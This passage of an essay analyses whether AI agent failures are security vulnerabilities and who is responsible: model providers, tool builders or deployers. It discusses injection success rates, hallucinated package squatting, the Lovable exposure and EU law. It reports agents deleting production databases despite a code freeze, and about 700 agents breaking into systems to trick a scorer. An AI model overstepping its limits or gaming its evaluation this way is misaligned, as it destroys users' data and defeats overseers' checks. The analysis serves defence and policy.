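- Something acts on the output without an adequate check.

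The first condition explains why an error rate alone says little about security. Suppose two models each invent a package name in 4% of answers. Model A always picks one of the same ten names, while model B makes up a new one every time. Over 50,000 answers, each model produces 2,000 invented names. An attacker who registers model A's ten names will own all 2,000 of those suggestions, but can do nothing useful about model B. If agents install 40% of the suggested packages unchecked, then for model A

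malicious installations = 50,000 × 0.04 × 0.4 = 800

and for model B the figure is zero. The two models are equally unreliable, and only one of them is worth attacking.

Predictability matters less if an attacker can retry cheaply without anyone noticing.

The second condition is easy to overlook because the attacker does not need to interact with the agent. With an invented package, the attacker only has to control an entry in a public registry. In other cases, it may be enough to make a service fail. *The Detour Is the Danger* (Ma, Li and colleagues, 2026) found that agents sometimes continue a task without a required protection after the service that provides it fails.

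Deployers have the most influence over the third condition. In the example, if the laboratory let its agent install packages only from an approved list, the 40% would fall to roughly zero, however often the model invented names. Human approval adds very little protection if the person approves every request.

The PocketOS deletion clearly met the third condition, since Railway's interface acted on the request at once. Nobody knows whether it met the other two. Deleting the volume in response to a mismatched credential may have been a rare accident, or the agent may do it one time in ten. It is also unclear whether an outsider could cause such a mismatch. The deletion therefore shows that the token was dangerous, but not that anyone could have used the agent to cause the deletion deliberately.

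These conditions also make exploitability depend on the setting. An invented package name is a serious risk in a laboratory whose agent can install any package, but almost no risk in one that restricts the agent to an approved list. A CVE entry describes a product, so it is a poor fit for a weakness that appears only when a particular model is combined with particular permissions and an unguarded registry.

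### How the three views classify the cases

The table gives the most likely verdict under each view. Verdicts under the narrow view follow Open WebUI's test, and those under the view that every flaw belongs in one reporting system use the four types on FLARE-AI's form.

| Case | A vulnerability requires a broken boundary | Unreliable behaviour is a security problem | One reporting system |
|---|---|---|---|
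| Replit deletion | Not a vulnerability, if the freeze was only an instruction | Security failure, because data became unavailable | Real-world incident |
| PocketOS deletion | Not a vulnerability in the agent; the token's scope is open to dispute | Security failure, for the same reason | Real-world incident, or security incident if the reporter considers a stolen token |
| Hugging Face intrusion | Vulnerabilities in the systems that the agents broke through | Security failure of the agents as well | Security incident |
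| Invented package name | Not a vulnerability in the agent's software | Vulnerability | Vulnerability, then security incident once it does harm |
| Weekly pass | Not a vulnerability, because the agent was allowed to grant access | Vulnerability | Hazard or vulnerability, depending on whether the reporter thinks of the cleaner |

The narrow view works best for the Hugging Face intrusion. Under Open WebUI's test, it doesn't matter that the intruder was a program. Engineers could find and repair the broken controls. But the view has no term for the other half of the problem, the tendency of hundreds of agents to look for a way in. The next group of agents might find different flaws.

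The intrusion also fits the Princeton researchers' argument imperfectly, because their main complaint is that agents behave inconsistently, and about 700 agents here did much the same thing. It more closely matches the risk CAISI describes from misaligned models, since the agents were trying to trick the scorer. The Princeton researchers would count it as a security matter on either ground.

PocketOS is the hardest case for the narrow view because a reviewer could reasonably decide it either way. Railway's interface carried out requests made with a valid token, as it was supposed to. But the account-wide token looks like an insecure default under the CVE Program's rules because, by Abdelwahab's account, the easiest way to create a token gave it more access than the work required.

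Supporters of a single reporting system have the least trouble with this question, because they can record a case before anyone has agreed how to classify it. Incident collections already do this. The AI Incident Database lists the Replit deletion, and an entry in the OECD's AI incident monitor, *AI Coding Agent Deletes PocketOS Production Database and Backups in 9 Seconds* (2026), classes the PocketOS deletion as an incident because it directly harmed the company and its customers. Neither listing required an attacker. Sorting cases on FLARE-AI's form still depends on the reporter's judgment.

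### What would settle the disagreement

The dispute is partly about definitions, and the CVE Program could settle that part by clarifying two points in its rules. The first is whether an agent "exploits" a weakness when no person directs it. The second is whether an instruction to a model, such as a code freeze, counts as an implicit security policy, which would make the Replit deletion a policy violation.

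Researchers could settle the remaining factual question by collecting accidental agent failures and asking testers, given only the access an outsider would have, to cause the same failures deliberately. Suppose an agent deletes the wrong volume in one of every 10,000 ordinary jobs. If testers can raise that rate to one in 20, the error is 500 times more likely when somebody tries to cause it, and calling it a mere accident would be misleading. If they can't raise the rate at all, calling the error a vulnerability adds no information.

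Testers would need to make many attempts to establish a negative result, and a more skilful attacker might still succeed. The test would still be more informative than arguing about whole categories, because probably only some hallucinations are exploitable.

The Princeton researchers would have good grounds for treating unreliability in general as a security problem if most accidental failures proved easy to trigger. If only a few did, checking each case for the three conditions would make more sense. Open WebUI's maintainers could accept either result and still close the report, because they may be unable to change the model that makes the error.

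## Who can repair the fault: model provider, tool builder or deployer?

Open WebUI's maintainers close reports about wrong answers partly because they did not train the model and cannot change it. This suggests a practical rule that whoever can prevent or repair a fault is responsible for it. The rule works well when only one party can do so, but often two or three can, and each can blame the others.

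### What each party controls

The model provider can train a model to ignore orders that arrive in data files, to ask when a request is ambiguous or to name cells more accurately. It also decides when to release a new version and, if it hosts the model, can filter its inputs and outputs. Almost all of these measures make a behavior more or less likely but don't guarantee or prevent it. The provider does not know which folder on a laboratory's server holds the raw data, so it cannot block access to it.

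The tool builder controls the code between the model and everything else. It writes the standing instructions and decides how to present outside text to the model. It can also check the arguments of each tool call, which are the values the model fills in. For example, when an agent calls a tool to save a table, the tool can check which folder the path leads to and reject the call if it isn't the results folder, regardless of why the model made the call. The builder can also isolate the code an agent runs, for example in a container with no network connection and no access to the rest of the machine.

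The deployer decides which accounts, files and data the agent can access and which actions need a person's approval. It also chooses the model and the tool, and can decide not to use an agent for a task. But it depends on documentation to know what the software enforces.

A hidden instruction usually has to get past all three parties before it does harm:

probability of harm = a × b × c

Here a is the probability that the model follows the instruction, b is the probability that the builder's checks let the resulting request through, and c is the probability that the deployer's permissions and reviewers let it take effect. If a is 0.02, b is 0.5 and c is 0.2, the probability of harm is 0.002, or one in 500. Halving any of the three halves that probability, so the calculation alone doesn't show which party is responsible. The parties differ in whether they can reduce their own probability to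 zero. A builder can make b zero for a forbidden folder with a working permission check, but no provider can promise that a is zero for every text an attacker might write.

For a wrong cell label, b and c are both close to 1, because the laboratory asked the agent to write labels in the report.

### The four causes of the wrong label

The table lists what each party could do about each possible cause of the wrong label on cluster 7.

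| Cause | Model provider | Tool builder | Deployer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chance error | Make such errors rarer through training | Query several models and flag disagreement | Have a biologist check the labels |
| Instruction hidden in the metadata | Train the model to ignore such orders | Keep comment fields out of the text that the model receives | Accept data only from known sources |
| Tool that drops duplicate genes | Nothing practical | Correct the loading function | Count the genes before and after loading |
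| Raw data overwritten | Make destructive actions rarer | Refuse to write over existing files | Grant read-only access |

The gene-dropping bug is the simplest case. The tool builder can fix it once for all users. A laboratory can only notice that some genes are missing, unless the tool is open source. In that case, the laboratory could fix its own copy, but it might have to repeat the work after every update.

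Either the tool builder or the deployer could have saved the raw data with an easy fix. The hidden instruction is harder to fix because each remedy has a drawback. For example, withholding the comment fields from the agent also withholds the useful remarks in them.

For the chance error, a builder that cannot retrain any model can still compare several. Yang (2026), in *mLLMCelltype*, describes a package that does this for cell labels. It combines the predictions of models from several providers and estimates how uncertain each label is. If three models each mislabel a cluster 10% of the time, and their errors are independent, the probability that at least two are wrong is

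3 × 0.1² × 0.9 + 0.1³ = 2.8%

A false majority would be even rarer, because two models would have to choose the same wrong name. But models trained on the same papers probably confuse the same cells, so the real gain is likely to be smaller.

In the package's security policy, mLLMCelltype's maintainers advise users about access keys, sensitive biological data sent to cloud services, and network security, but not about wrong labels. They ask people to report vulnerabilities privately and promise to acknowledge each report within 48 hours. A biologist who found a wrong label would more naturally use the public issue tracker that Yang lists for bug reports.

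### Vulnerabilities that need a model to work

Builders can repair many flaws even when the attack goes through the model. *Towards Demystifying and Repairing LLM-in-the-Loop Vulnerabilities* (Ma, Rong and colleagues, 2026) defines an LLM-in-the-loop vulnerability as one that an attacker can exploit only if a language model does something, such as writing malicious code or choosing a tool. It distinguishes these from LLM-ecosystem vulnerabilities, which are in software that works with language models but can be exploited without the model doing anything.

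The study began with 2,888 known vulnerabilities in 230 open-source components, listed by Huntr, a platform that pays people to find flaws in AI software. Five security researchers read the descriptions, attack demonstrations and patches. They put 41 in the first group and 75 in the second, and judged the rest unrelated to language models. Most published flaws in this kind of software therefore raise no new question about who should repair them.

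Ma and colleagues then tested whether AI agents could repair the 116 flaws. They combined five repair agents with four models (GPT-4o, GPT-5.2-Codex, DeepSeek-V4-Pro and MiniMax-M2.5). A repair counted only if the software still built, blocked every version of the attack and passed all tests of its ordinary functions. On average, the 20 combinations repaired 25.8% of the model-in-the-loop flaws and 36.6% of the others.

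The next table divides the 41 model-in-the-loop flaws by what the model does in the attack. The last column pools the attempts of all 20 configurations. Two of the repair agents work only on Python projects, so they attempted fewer flaws.

| What the model does | Flaws | Attempts that succeeded |
|---|---|---|
| Writes code or an expression that the software runs | 20 | 34% |
| Writes a database query that the software runs | 7 | 12% |
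| Chooses a tool or fills in its arguments | 7 | 10% |
| Writes content that the software displays unsafely | 4 | 8% |
| Writes output that the software parses or passes on unsafely | 3 | 55% |

One of the database flaws shows why these repairs can be difficult. LlamaIndex, a framework that connects models to data, ran queries that a model had written. An attacker could lead the model to include an "attach" command, which can create a file on the machine. A repair agent wrote a patch that searched each query for dangerous words, but it also rejected harmless queries that used "attach" as a name. The human developers configured the database to refuse the attach action and still allow ordinary reads, so their repair works however the model words the query.

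Depending on the repair agent, 27% to 44% of failed repairs left at least one version of the attack working, and 11% to 25% stopped the attack by breaking something useful.

The gap between the two groups varied widely. The agent OpenHands with GPT-5.2-Codex repaired the most flaws overall, fixing 54% of the model-in-the-loop flaws and 56% of the others. With DeepSeek-V4-Pro, the same agent fixed 41% of the model-in-the-loop flaws and 60% of the others. When Ma and colleagues adjusted for one factor at a time, such as severity or programming language, the odds of a successful repair were 40 to 44% lower for model-in-the-loop flaws. When they adjusted for all the factors together, the odds were 22% lower, but they give no confidence interval for that figure. Companies have since released stronger models, so repair agents may now do better on both groups.

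The human repairs matter more for the division of responsibility. Developers had fixed all 41 model-in-the-loop flaws by changing the software around the model. Their patches were larger than those for the other group, with a median of 43 changed lines compared with 14, but none required a provider to retrain a model. The tests replayed malicious output that the researchers had prepared in advance instead of using live models. They therefore measured whether the software, which the builder controls, stays safe after an attacker has fooled the model.

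A builder therefore can't reject a report just because the attack goes through a model. But the study doesn't show that builders can repair every such weakness, because its tests needed a repaired version of the software for comparison. If a comment makes an agent mislabel a cluster, there is no repaired version to compare with, so the study would have excluded that case.

### Why a lower injection rate is not a patch

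A provider can train a model to follow injected instructions less often. This is an improvement, but a success rate per attempt means little without the number of attempts. Suppose a new model follows an injected instruction in 0.5% of attempts, down from 5% for its predecessor. For a given number of independent attempts, the earlier formula gives the attacker's chance of succeeding at least once against each model.

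| Attempts | Old model (5%) | New model (0.5%) |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5% | 0.5% |
| 10 | 40% | 5% |
| 100 | 99% | 39% |
| 500 | Nearly 100% | 92% |

The new model is ten times better at resisting a single attempt but hardly better at resisting 500. To keep the attacker's chance of succeeding at least once in 500 attempts down to 5%, the provider would have to cut the success rate per attempt another fiftyfold, to about 0.01%.

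The improvement helps more against an attacker who can't retry. If an attacker plants one comment in a public dataset and 1,000 laboratories each analyse the dataset once, about 50 of the old agents would comply, but only about five of the new ones. The protection a deployer gets from a better model therefore depends on whether the attacker wants many victims or one in particular, and on how many attempts the deployer allows.

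After OpenClaw's developers replaced their denylist with an allowlist, the guard blocked a forbidden change on the 500th attempt just as it did on the first. Anyone can test that patch, and an advisory can identify the version that contains it. A model provider, by contrast, can only report how often its model complied with a particular set of test attacks. Attackers will write new ones, and a later version of the model may comply more often.

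### The Lovable dispute

Lovable is a Swedish company whose agent builds web applications from descriptions in plain language. The applications run mostly in the visitor's browser and query a database directly, usually one hosted by Supabase. The key that the browser sends is public by design, so the database needs row-level security rules to limit which rows each visitor can read or change. Without those rules, anyone can alter a request and download a whole table.

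In March 2025 two employees of Replit, a competitor, scanned 1,645 Lovable projects and found inadequate access rules in 170 of them, about 10%. They checked only home pages, so the true share may have been higher. Palmer (2025), in *Statement on CVE-2025-48757*, writes that they could read names, phone numbers, payment details and access keys. Palmer later added a record marked as paid, without paying, to a paid site that a Lovable employee maintained.

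The two reported the problem to Lovable on 21 March and again on 14 April. Ten days after the second report, Lovable introduced a security scanner, but according to Palmer it checked only whether a rule existed, not whether it was correct. The CVE entry, which appeared on 29 May, describes insufficient row-level rules that let strangers read or write data on the generated sites.

Lovable disputes the entry. NVD's *CVE-2025-48757 Detail* (2025) is tagged "Disputed" and gives the supplier's reason, that each customer "accepts a responsibility over protecting the data of their application". This note was added after publication, since it does not appear in CERT.hr's *CVE-2025-48757* (2025), a copy from 30 May. INCIBE's *CVE-2025-48757* (2025) still included it when that version last changed, in April 2026. In the note, Lovable disputes who was responsible but does not deny that strangers could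 read the data.

A Lovable spokesperson told Wired, as quoted in Futurism's *Vibe Coded Apps Are Spilling Users' Personal Information*, that how an app is configured "is ultimately the creator's responsibility". This position has some merit, because only the customer knows which data should be public. A restaurant wants strangers to read its menu but not its bookings, and an agent might not be able to tell from a one-line description which database table to make public.

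But Lovable's customers typed a description and its agent wrote the application, so they never configured anything in the usual sense. Many had probably never heard of row-level security. Palmer complained that the default left data open unless the customer asked for protection. That default probably falls under the CVE Program's rule on insecure defaults, since it must have surprised many people.

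Lovable has also called it an industry-wide problem with how people configure Supabase. Cybernews' *Apps built on Lovable AI expose passport details and 200,000 chat messages* reports two later scans by security firms. Crissy Field found 34,545 Lovable projects that used Supabase, and 24,664 of them (71%) returned database records without a login. Some of those records were presumably meant to be public, but 7,403 sites exposed email addresses. UpGuard examined about 300,000 domains with signs of Supabase and found readable tables in 16,326 databases, equal to roughly 5% of the number of domains. The two percentages are not directly comparable because the scans used different methods and counted different things, but such a large gap gives some reason to doubt that Supabase's other customers had the problem to the same degree.

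Sometimes the generated rule exists but is wrong. TechRadar's *Lovable accused of hosting malware-ridden apps exposing thousands of users* describes an education application whose access check was reversed, so it blocked people who had logged in and admitted those who had not. The application exposed more than 18,000 user records. Taimur Khan, the researcher who found the error, thought AI might have introduced it when generating the code. If so, an ordinary mistake by a model became a conventional security vulnerability when the customer published the application. Lovable replied that every project gets a free scan before publication and that acting on the results is up to the developer.

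In April 2026, a researcher used a free Lovable account to view other users' source code, login credentials and chats, according to Techzine's *Lovable under fire over data breach*. Lovable first denied that this was a breach and pointed to the settings for public projects. It then accepted that its design had been unclear and closed off access to the chats. Only Lovable could repair the flaw, not its customers, but it evidently did not do so quickly. Someone had already reported the problem through the bug bounty platform HackerOne, where staff regarded the visibility as intended and took the report no further.

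Lovable has since taken on more of the work. Lovable (2026) announced on 1 June that a scan of 10 to 15 seconds would run automatically before each publication, checking for missing row-level rules among other things. An automatic repair feature can correct simple problems if the customer turns it on. According to Lovable's documentation, administrators can also block publication while critical problems remain, and new workspaces for large organisations have this block enabled by default. The documentation still states that customers are responsible for making sure their app is secure enough for its use. Lovable's ability to check for the problem on every customer's behalf weakens the argument that only customers could have prevented it.

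### Biomni's warning

Biomni is a biomedical agent from Stanford University that plans experiments and analyses data by writing and running its own code. One example command in its documentation asks it to label cell types in single-cell data. A copy of the documentation warns that the agent "executes LLM-generated code with full system privileges", can access files, the network and system commands, and should run in an isolated environment in production.

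The warning is honest and useful, and it leaves isolation to the deployer. A laboratory that follows it has to build a container around what the developers call a "massive" software environment, with about 11 gigabytes of reference data, and decide which of its own files the agent may reach. Without this isolation, the agent can reach every file that the account running it can open, which may include the file where the documentation recommends storing the laboratory's access keys.

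The web interface makes isolation more important. By default it listens for connections from other machines. The deployer can require an access code, but the default code is printed in the public documentation. Anyone on the same network might therefore be able to give orders to an agent that runs whatever code it writes, unless a firewall or a changed setting prevents it. The developers could limit connections to the local machine by changing one default setting, which would take far less work than setting up a container.

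Biomni's developers also offer a hosted version on a Stanford website. A biologist who uses it can't put the agent in a container, so isolating one user's code from another's is up to whoever runs the site.

### Shared-responsibility frameworks

Cloud computing companies faced this problem before agents existed. They published shared-responsibility models, which list the security tasks that belong to the provider and those that belong to the customer. The customer's share is usually smallest for a finished application and largest for rented machines.

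Microsoft's *Describe the shared responsibility model* applies the same idea to AI, dividing a system into three layers. The AI platform runs the model. The AI application, including its configuration, data sources and plugins, connects to that platform. AI usage covers what people type, the organisation's policies and its human oversight. The provider typically secures the machines and the model's hosting environment and supplies safety controls for the platform. Microsoft explains elsewhere that responsibility for the rest depends on whether the customer buys a finished service, a platform to build on or only the infrastructure.

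The Microsoft model has two parties, provider and customer, so a separate tool builder has no obvious place in it. If a laboratory rents a model from Microsoft and connects it to a free labelling tool, the tool is part of the application that the laboratory deploys. The laboratory would then be responsible for the gene-dropping bug, even though an outside developer wrote the code and only that developer could easily correct it for everyone.

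*Who's Responsible When AI Goes Wrong* (2026), from the industry group Coalition for Secure AI (CoSAI), describes a model provider blaming the configuration, a cloud provider blaming its customer and an application team blaming the model's limits. An earlier proposal for CoSAI's work, *Shared Responsibility Model for AI*, considered adopting Microsoft's shared responsibility model but objected that it predated agents and left out industry-specific and regional rules. Microsoft now has a separate responsibility model for agents, which its *AI security best practices* lists alongside the general one.

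CoSAI's *AI Shared Responsibility Framework* (2026) includes an appendix on evidence, with sections for each layer, for agents and for what buyers might require from vendors. This appendix could matter as much as the division of responsibility, because a laboratory responsible for permissions can do little unless the builder has shown it which permissions the software enforces.

Replit's *Shared responsibility model* makes Replit responsible for the security of its agent and platform and for reasonable default settings, and makes customers responsible for the contents of their applications. This division is hard to apply when Replit's agent wrote those contents. If the agent leaves out an access rule, the omission is both a failure of the agent and a defect in the customer's application.

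Replit puts more responsibility on customers when they have made a clear choice. In Axios' *AI vibe-coding apps leak sensitive data* (2026), its chief executive, Amjad Masad, says that users choose whether an app is public or private and that strangers can be expected to reach a public one. That is reasonable if the customer understood the choice, but it doesn't settle whether a public app should also reveal everything in its database.

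### Should the party with the cheapest fix be responsible?

When two parties could each have prevented a harm, one possible rule is to hold responsible the one that could have done so at lower cost. Writers on the economics of accident law call this party the cheapest cost avoider. The rule doesn't depend on how a vulnerability is defined, and it discourages a builder from leaving every customer to do work that the builder could do once.

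If the owners of the 24,664 Lovable projects that Crissy Field found open each spent an hour learning about row-level rules and checking their own, they would spend about 25,000 hours in total. Five Lovable engineers working on better defaults for a year would spend about 10,000. Both totals are guesses, but each new customer adds to the customers' combined work and barely adds to Lovable's. The rule therefore favours having Lovable fix the default.

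The answer is different for deciding which database tables to make public. The restaurant's owner can decide that in seconds, while Lovable might never be sure. The arrangement that takes the least work for both is probably for Lovable to keep every table private by default and ask the owner, in plain words, before making one public.

The PocketOS deletion also could have been guarded against by more than one cheap precaution. Railway could have extended its website's 48-hour delay to its programming interface sooner, which would have protected every customer. PocketOS could have kept a recent backup with another company, which would also have protected it if Railway had failed. Under the rule, Railway should have supplied the delay and PocketOS the backup. The rule works better when applied to each precaution separately than when used to assign the whole accident to one party.

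Comparing the costs of precautions is also unreliable because outsiders rarely know them and each party has a reason to exaggerate its own. A precaution may also be cheap because it does very little, like an approval request that users always accept. A fair comparison therefore has to divide the cost by the harm avoided. A precaution that costs $1,000 and prevents 1% of the expected harm costs $1,000 per percentage point, while one that costs $5,000 and prevents 50% costs $100 per percentage point.

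Who can repair the chance error on cluster 7 depends on how many labels there are. Retraining a model just to stop it confusing two types of cell would be far too expensive, while a biologist can look up the CD3 genes for one cluster in a few minutes. But nobody knows in advance which label is wrong, so the biologist would have to check every cluster. At five minutes each, 100 clusters would take more than eight hours, and the laboratory may have bought the agent to avoid that work.

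The tool builder can shorten the check. If the tool marks the ten least certain labels, the biologist needs only 50 minutes to review them. This helps only if the wrong label is among those ten, and it won't be if the agent mislabels T cells as natural killer cells with high confidence.

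## What contracts and the law say about responsibility

A laboratory might buy an agent so that it doesn't have to check every cell label, but its contract with the model provider may require it to check them anyway. That contract divides losses only among the parties that agreed to it, so a patient whose doctor relied on a wrong label has to turn to the general law. The European Union is now rewriting much of that law for software.

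### Provider terms and "as is" licences

In a July 2026 copy of its terms of use, OpenAI warns that output may not always be accurate and that users should not treat it as their only source of facts. Users agree to evaluate output before using or sharing it, with human review where appropriate. They also agree not to use output about a person in ways that could affect that person legally or materially, such as to make medical decisions. A doctor who uses a model's label for a cell to choose a patient's treatment violates these terms, but a biologist who uses the same label in a paper on anonymous samples probably complies.

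Business customers accept different terms. OpenAI's November 2023 terms made them "solely responsible" for all use of the output and for evaluating its accuracy, though OpenAI may have revised this wording since. Anthropic (2024) also made customers responsible for evaluating output in its commercial terms of March 2024, and a reseller's later copy of Anthropic's terms has the same clause. The March 2024 terms also required customers to warn their own users not to rely on factual claims without checking them independently. A company that built a cell-labelling agent under those terms would have had to give this warning to every laboratory it sold to.

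Anthropic's *Consumer Terms of Service* contain a similar warning about accuracy for individual subscribers. These terms cover the Free, Pro and Max plans, while commercial terms cover the API, Team and Enterprise plans, even for the same coding tool. Two members of one laboratory could therefore run identical analyses under different contracts.

As worded, these clauses apply to wrong output whatever its cause. If a hidden instruction makes the model write "natural killer cells", the customer has still agreed to evaluate that output.

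The MIT licence, one of the most widely used open-source licences, provides software "as is", without any warranty, and excludes the authors' liability for any claim or damages. It doesn't require users to check their results. If a tool under this licence drops genes, the laboratory has no claim against the authors unless some law overrides the exclusion.

### Moffatt v. Air Canada

In November 2022 Jake Moffatt's grandmother died, and Moffatt asked a chatbot on Air Canada's website about reduced fares for bereaved passengers. The chatbot replied that customers who had already travelled could apply within 90 days of the ticket being issued. It also linked to a page with the opposite rule, that the airline did not accept applications after travel. Moffatt bought two flights and applied within a week, but the airline refused.

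The case went to the Civil Resolution Tribunal in British Columbia, which handles small claims. Rivers (2024), in *Moffatt v. Air Canada*, ordered the airline to pay 812.02 Canadian dollars, of which 650.88 was damages and the rest interest and fees. The legal basis was negligent misrepresentation, which has five elements. Rivers found all of them:

- Air Canada owed Moffatt a duty of care, because it was selling a service to a consumer.
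- The chatbot's statement was misleading.
- Air Canada had not taken reasonable care to make the chatbot accurate.
- Moffatt reasonably relied on the statement. Customers did not have to check one part of the website against another.
- This reliance caused a loss, because Moffatt would not have flown at the last minute for the full fare.

The airline argued that it was not liable for information from its agents or representatives, including a chatbot. Rivers took this to imply that the chatbot was a separate legal entity responsible for its own actions, and called it "a remarkable submission". Rivers found that the chatbot was part of the website and that the airline was responsible for everything on the site, whether it came from an ordinary page or the chatbot.

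Business Law Today treats the case as a reminder that companies are liable for what their AI tools do, but notes that it is not a court decision. Courts do not have to follow it. Rivers decided the case on written submissions, and Air Canada provided no information about how its chatbot worked. The decision does not show that the chatbot used a language model. It also gives the combined price of the two tickets as $1,630.36 instead of $1,640.36, and another $10 error in the reduced fare means that Moffatt received $20 too little in damages.

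More importantly, Rivers never had to decide whether a disclaimer would have protected Air Canada, because the airline relied on conditions in its tariff but did not produce them. In *Moffatt v. Air Canada, 2024 BCCRT 149*, an email exchange among law academics, Low (2024) asked what the conditions were and whether they would survive scrutiny if used against a consumer. In the same exchange, Steve Hedley called the case a low-level decision with a rather superficial analysis.

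A laboratory that sued over a wrong cell label would probably find it harder than Moffatt did to show that it reasonably relied on the output, because it has professional staff and may have agreed in writing to evaluate that output. Its case would be stronger if the seller had advertised that the labels needed no review.

### Three EU laws and their dates

The EU's AI Act and *Cyber Resilience Act* (2024) set duties for companies before anything goes wrong. The EU's Product Liability Directive, *Directive (EU) 2024/2853* (2024), gives injured people a right to compensation.

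| Rule | What it turns on | When it applies |
|---|---|---|
| AI Act, Article 15 | Accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity | From 2 December 2027 or 2 August 2028 |
| AI Act, Article 25 | Which party has the duties | The same dates |
| Cyber Resilience Act | Security | Reporting since 11 September 2026, most other duties from 11 December 2027 |
| Product Liability Directive | Safety, which both kinds of failure can affect | To products placed on the market or put into service after 8 December 2026 |

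An amending law that entered into force on 27 July 2026 set the AI Act's current dates, as the National Law Review reported that month. The later date is for AI in products that already have their own EU safety rules. The Product Liability Directive originally referred to products placed on the market after 9 December 2026, but the European Union's *Corrigendum to Directive (EU) 2024/2853* (2026) moved that date back by a day. According to EU Monitor's *Directive 2024/2853*, member states still have until 9 December to put the directive into national law.

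### The AI Act

Article 15 applies to high-risk systems, a legal category that includes AI used for hiring or credit scoring, and AI in certain regulated products. These systems must achieve an appropriate level of accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity, and perform consistently in those respects throughout their life. Robustness here means coping with errors, faults and inconsistencies. Cybersecurity means resisting outsiders who exploit weaknesses to change the system's behaviour or output.

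Article 15 gives some support to the Princeton researchers, who want official guidance for agents to cover reliability as well as attacks, but it treats the two separately. Under the Cyber Resilience Act, a high-risk AI system that meets that act's security requirements also counts as meeting the cybersecurity part of Article 15, as far as the requirements overlap. This does not apply to accuracy, so an agent could meet the security requirements and still fail Article 15 because it mislabels too many cells.

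Under Article 25, a company becomes the provider of a high-risk system, and takes on these duties, if it puts its own name on the system, substantially modifies it, or repurposes another system in a way that makes it high-risk. A hospital that turned a general-purpose agent into a diagnostic tool might therefore become a provider. Suppliers of models, tools and other components must agree in writing to give the provider the information and technical access it needs. Suppliers of free open-source components are exempt from this requirement, unless the component is a general-purpose AI model.

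### The Cyber Resilience Act

The Cyber Resilience Act covers software and hardware that can connect to a device or network. It uses three terms for a security flaw, each narrower than the last.

| Term | Condition | Consequence for the manufacturer |
|---|---|---|
| Vulnerability | A cyber threat can exploit the weakness | Must handle it while supporting the product |
| Exploitable vulnerability | An adversary could use it effectively under practical conditions | Must not release the product if the flaw is known |
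| Actively exploited vulnerability | Reliable evidence shows that a malicious actor has used it without the system owner's permission | Must report it |

The broadest term may not require an attacker. The act takes its definition of a cyber threat from a 2019 EU regulation, which includes any potential circumstance or event that could harm information systems or their users. A network time-out that leads an agent to corrupt data could arguably qualify. A chance error on an unchanged input fits less well, because it is hard to identify anything outside the product that exploits the weakness.

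The reporting duty applies only when there is an attacker. *Vulnerability Coordination Under the Cyber Resilience Act* (Ruohonen and Timmers, 2024) includes it among the law's new mandates. According to the glossary entry *Actively exploited vulnerability*, a manufacturer must notify the designated national response team and ENISA, the EU's cybersecurity agency, within 24 hours of becoming aware of active exploitation. It must send a fuller notification within 72 hours and another once a remedy exists.

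Manufacturers must also report severe incidents that affect a product's security, which the act defines as those that damage the availability, authenticity, integrity or confidentiality of data or functions. The definition doesn't mention malice, so an agent that destroyed important data by itself might trigger a report even if no one had exploited a vulnerability. The European Parliament's *Cyber Resilience Act*, a summary of the law, adds that anyone may report a vulnerability voluntarily. This partly provides the single reporting system that Longpre and colleagues want, but it's still unclear whether a biologist could use it to report an ordinary wrong label.

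The act leaves out much of the software in this field. It does not apply to medical devices or in vitro diagnostics (tests on samples such as blood), which have their own rules. It covers free open-source software only if someone supplies that software commercially, although foundations and companies that support such software for commercial use have lighter duties. It covers cloud services only if a product needs them to perform one of its functions and the product's manufacturer is responsible for their design. An agent that exists only as a website may therefore fall outside the act.

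A company that builds free components into a commercial product must take care with them. If it finds a vulnerability in one, it should tell the maintainers, fix the problem and share the fix where appropriate. If the gene-dropping bug counts as a vulnerability, this would get the fix to the maintainers, who could distribute it to everyone.

### The Product Liability Directive

The preamble to the European Union's *Directive on liability for defective products* (2024) explains that software is a product whether people install it or use it over the internet, and that the developer of an AI system counts as its manufacturer. Under the directive, injured people have to prove that a product was defective, that damage occurred and that the defect caused it. Unlike Moffatt, they do not have to prove negligence.

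The preamble also excludes information, such as the contents of an e-book. A court could treat a wrong cell label as information, in which case the directive would not apply. It seems more likely that a court would treat it as damage done by defective software, because the preamble mentions AI systems and recognises that software can cause damage "through its execution". No court has yet had the chance to decide, since the directive does not cover products placed on the market before December.

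A product is defective if it lacks the safety that people are entitled to expect or that the law requires. Courts must consider cybersecurity requirements where they are relevant to safety, but a product can also be defective without any security flaw. A manufacturer that designs a product able to develop unexpected behaviour remains liable for harm that behaviour causes.

The directive limits how far a builder can reduce its liability by promising little. On the narrow view of vulnerabilities, if a builder warns that an agent deletes files without asking, the deletion counts as expected behaviour. Under the directive, a court considers such a warning when it assesses what people could expect, but a warning alone cannot make a defective product safe. A company also cannot use a contract to exclude its liability to the injured person, so the provider terms that make customers "solely responsible"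 have no effect on a patient's claim under the directive.

The right to compensation is narrow, however. It belongs only to natural persons and covers death, injury, damage to property and loss of data. It excludes property used exclusively for professional purposes and any data used for professional purposes, even if the owner also uses the data privately. It also excludes purely financial loss and breaches of privacy. PocketOS could not claim compensation under the directive for its deleted database, but a consumer whose agent erased family photographs could claim the cost of restoring them.

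### The wrong label in a hospital

Suppose that in 2029 a company sells hospitals in the EU an agent that labels blood cells for diagnosis. The agent uses a rented model and a loading tool that volunteers wrote and released for free. The agent mistakes a patient's T cells for natural killer cells, and the doctor chooses the wrong treatment, which injures the patient. The mistake could have been a chance error by the model, or it could have happened because an outsider who knew about the gene-dropping bug tampered with the data file so that it listed the CD3 genes twice.

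| Rule | Chance error by the model | Exploited bug in the tool |
|---|---|---|
| Model provider's terms | The company had agreed to evaluate the output | The terms do not make the provider responsible for the tool |
| AI Act, Article 15, if the agent is high-risk | Accuracy | Cybersecurity |
| Cyber Resilience Act | Does not apply to a diagnostic product | Does not apply to a diagnostic product |
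| Product Liability Directive | The patient can claim if the error rate makes the agent unsafe | The patient can claim, and the outsider's role does not reduce the company's liability |

The patient could recover the same damages from the company in either version but could prove a defect more easily in the second, because an expert could load the same file again and watch the genes disappear. With the chance error, a second run might give the right answer, and one wrong label doesn't show that an agent is unsafe. If the agent mislabelled 0.5% of clusters and human specialists mislabelled 2%, the company could reasonably argue that nobody was entitled to expect better. That argument would fail if the agent's rate were 10%.

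The directive makes it easier for the patient to prove a defect. If the claim is plausible, a court can order the company to disclose evidence such as test results, and must presume a defect if the company does not comply. The court must also presume a defect if the patient shows that one is likely and the case is so technical that proving it would be excessively difficult. It can also hold a missing log against the company if the law required the product to keep one. The company can try to rebut any of these presumptions.

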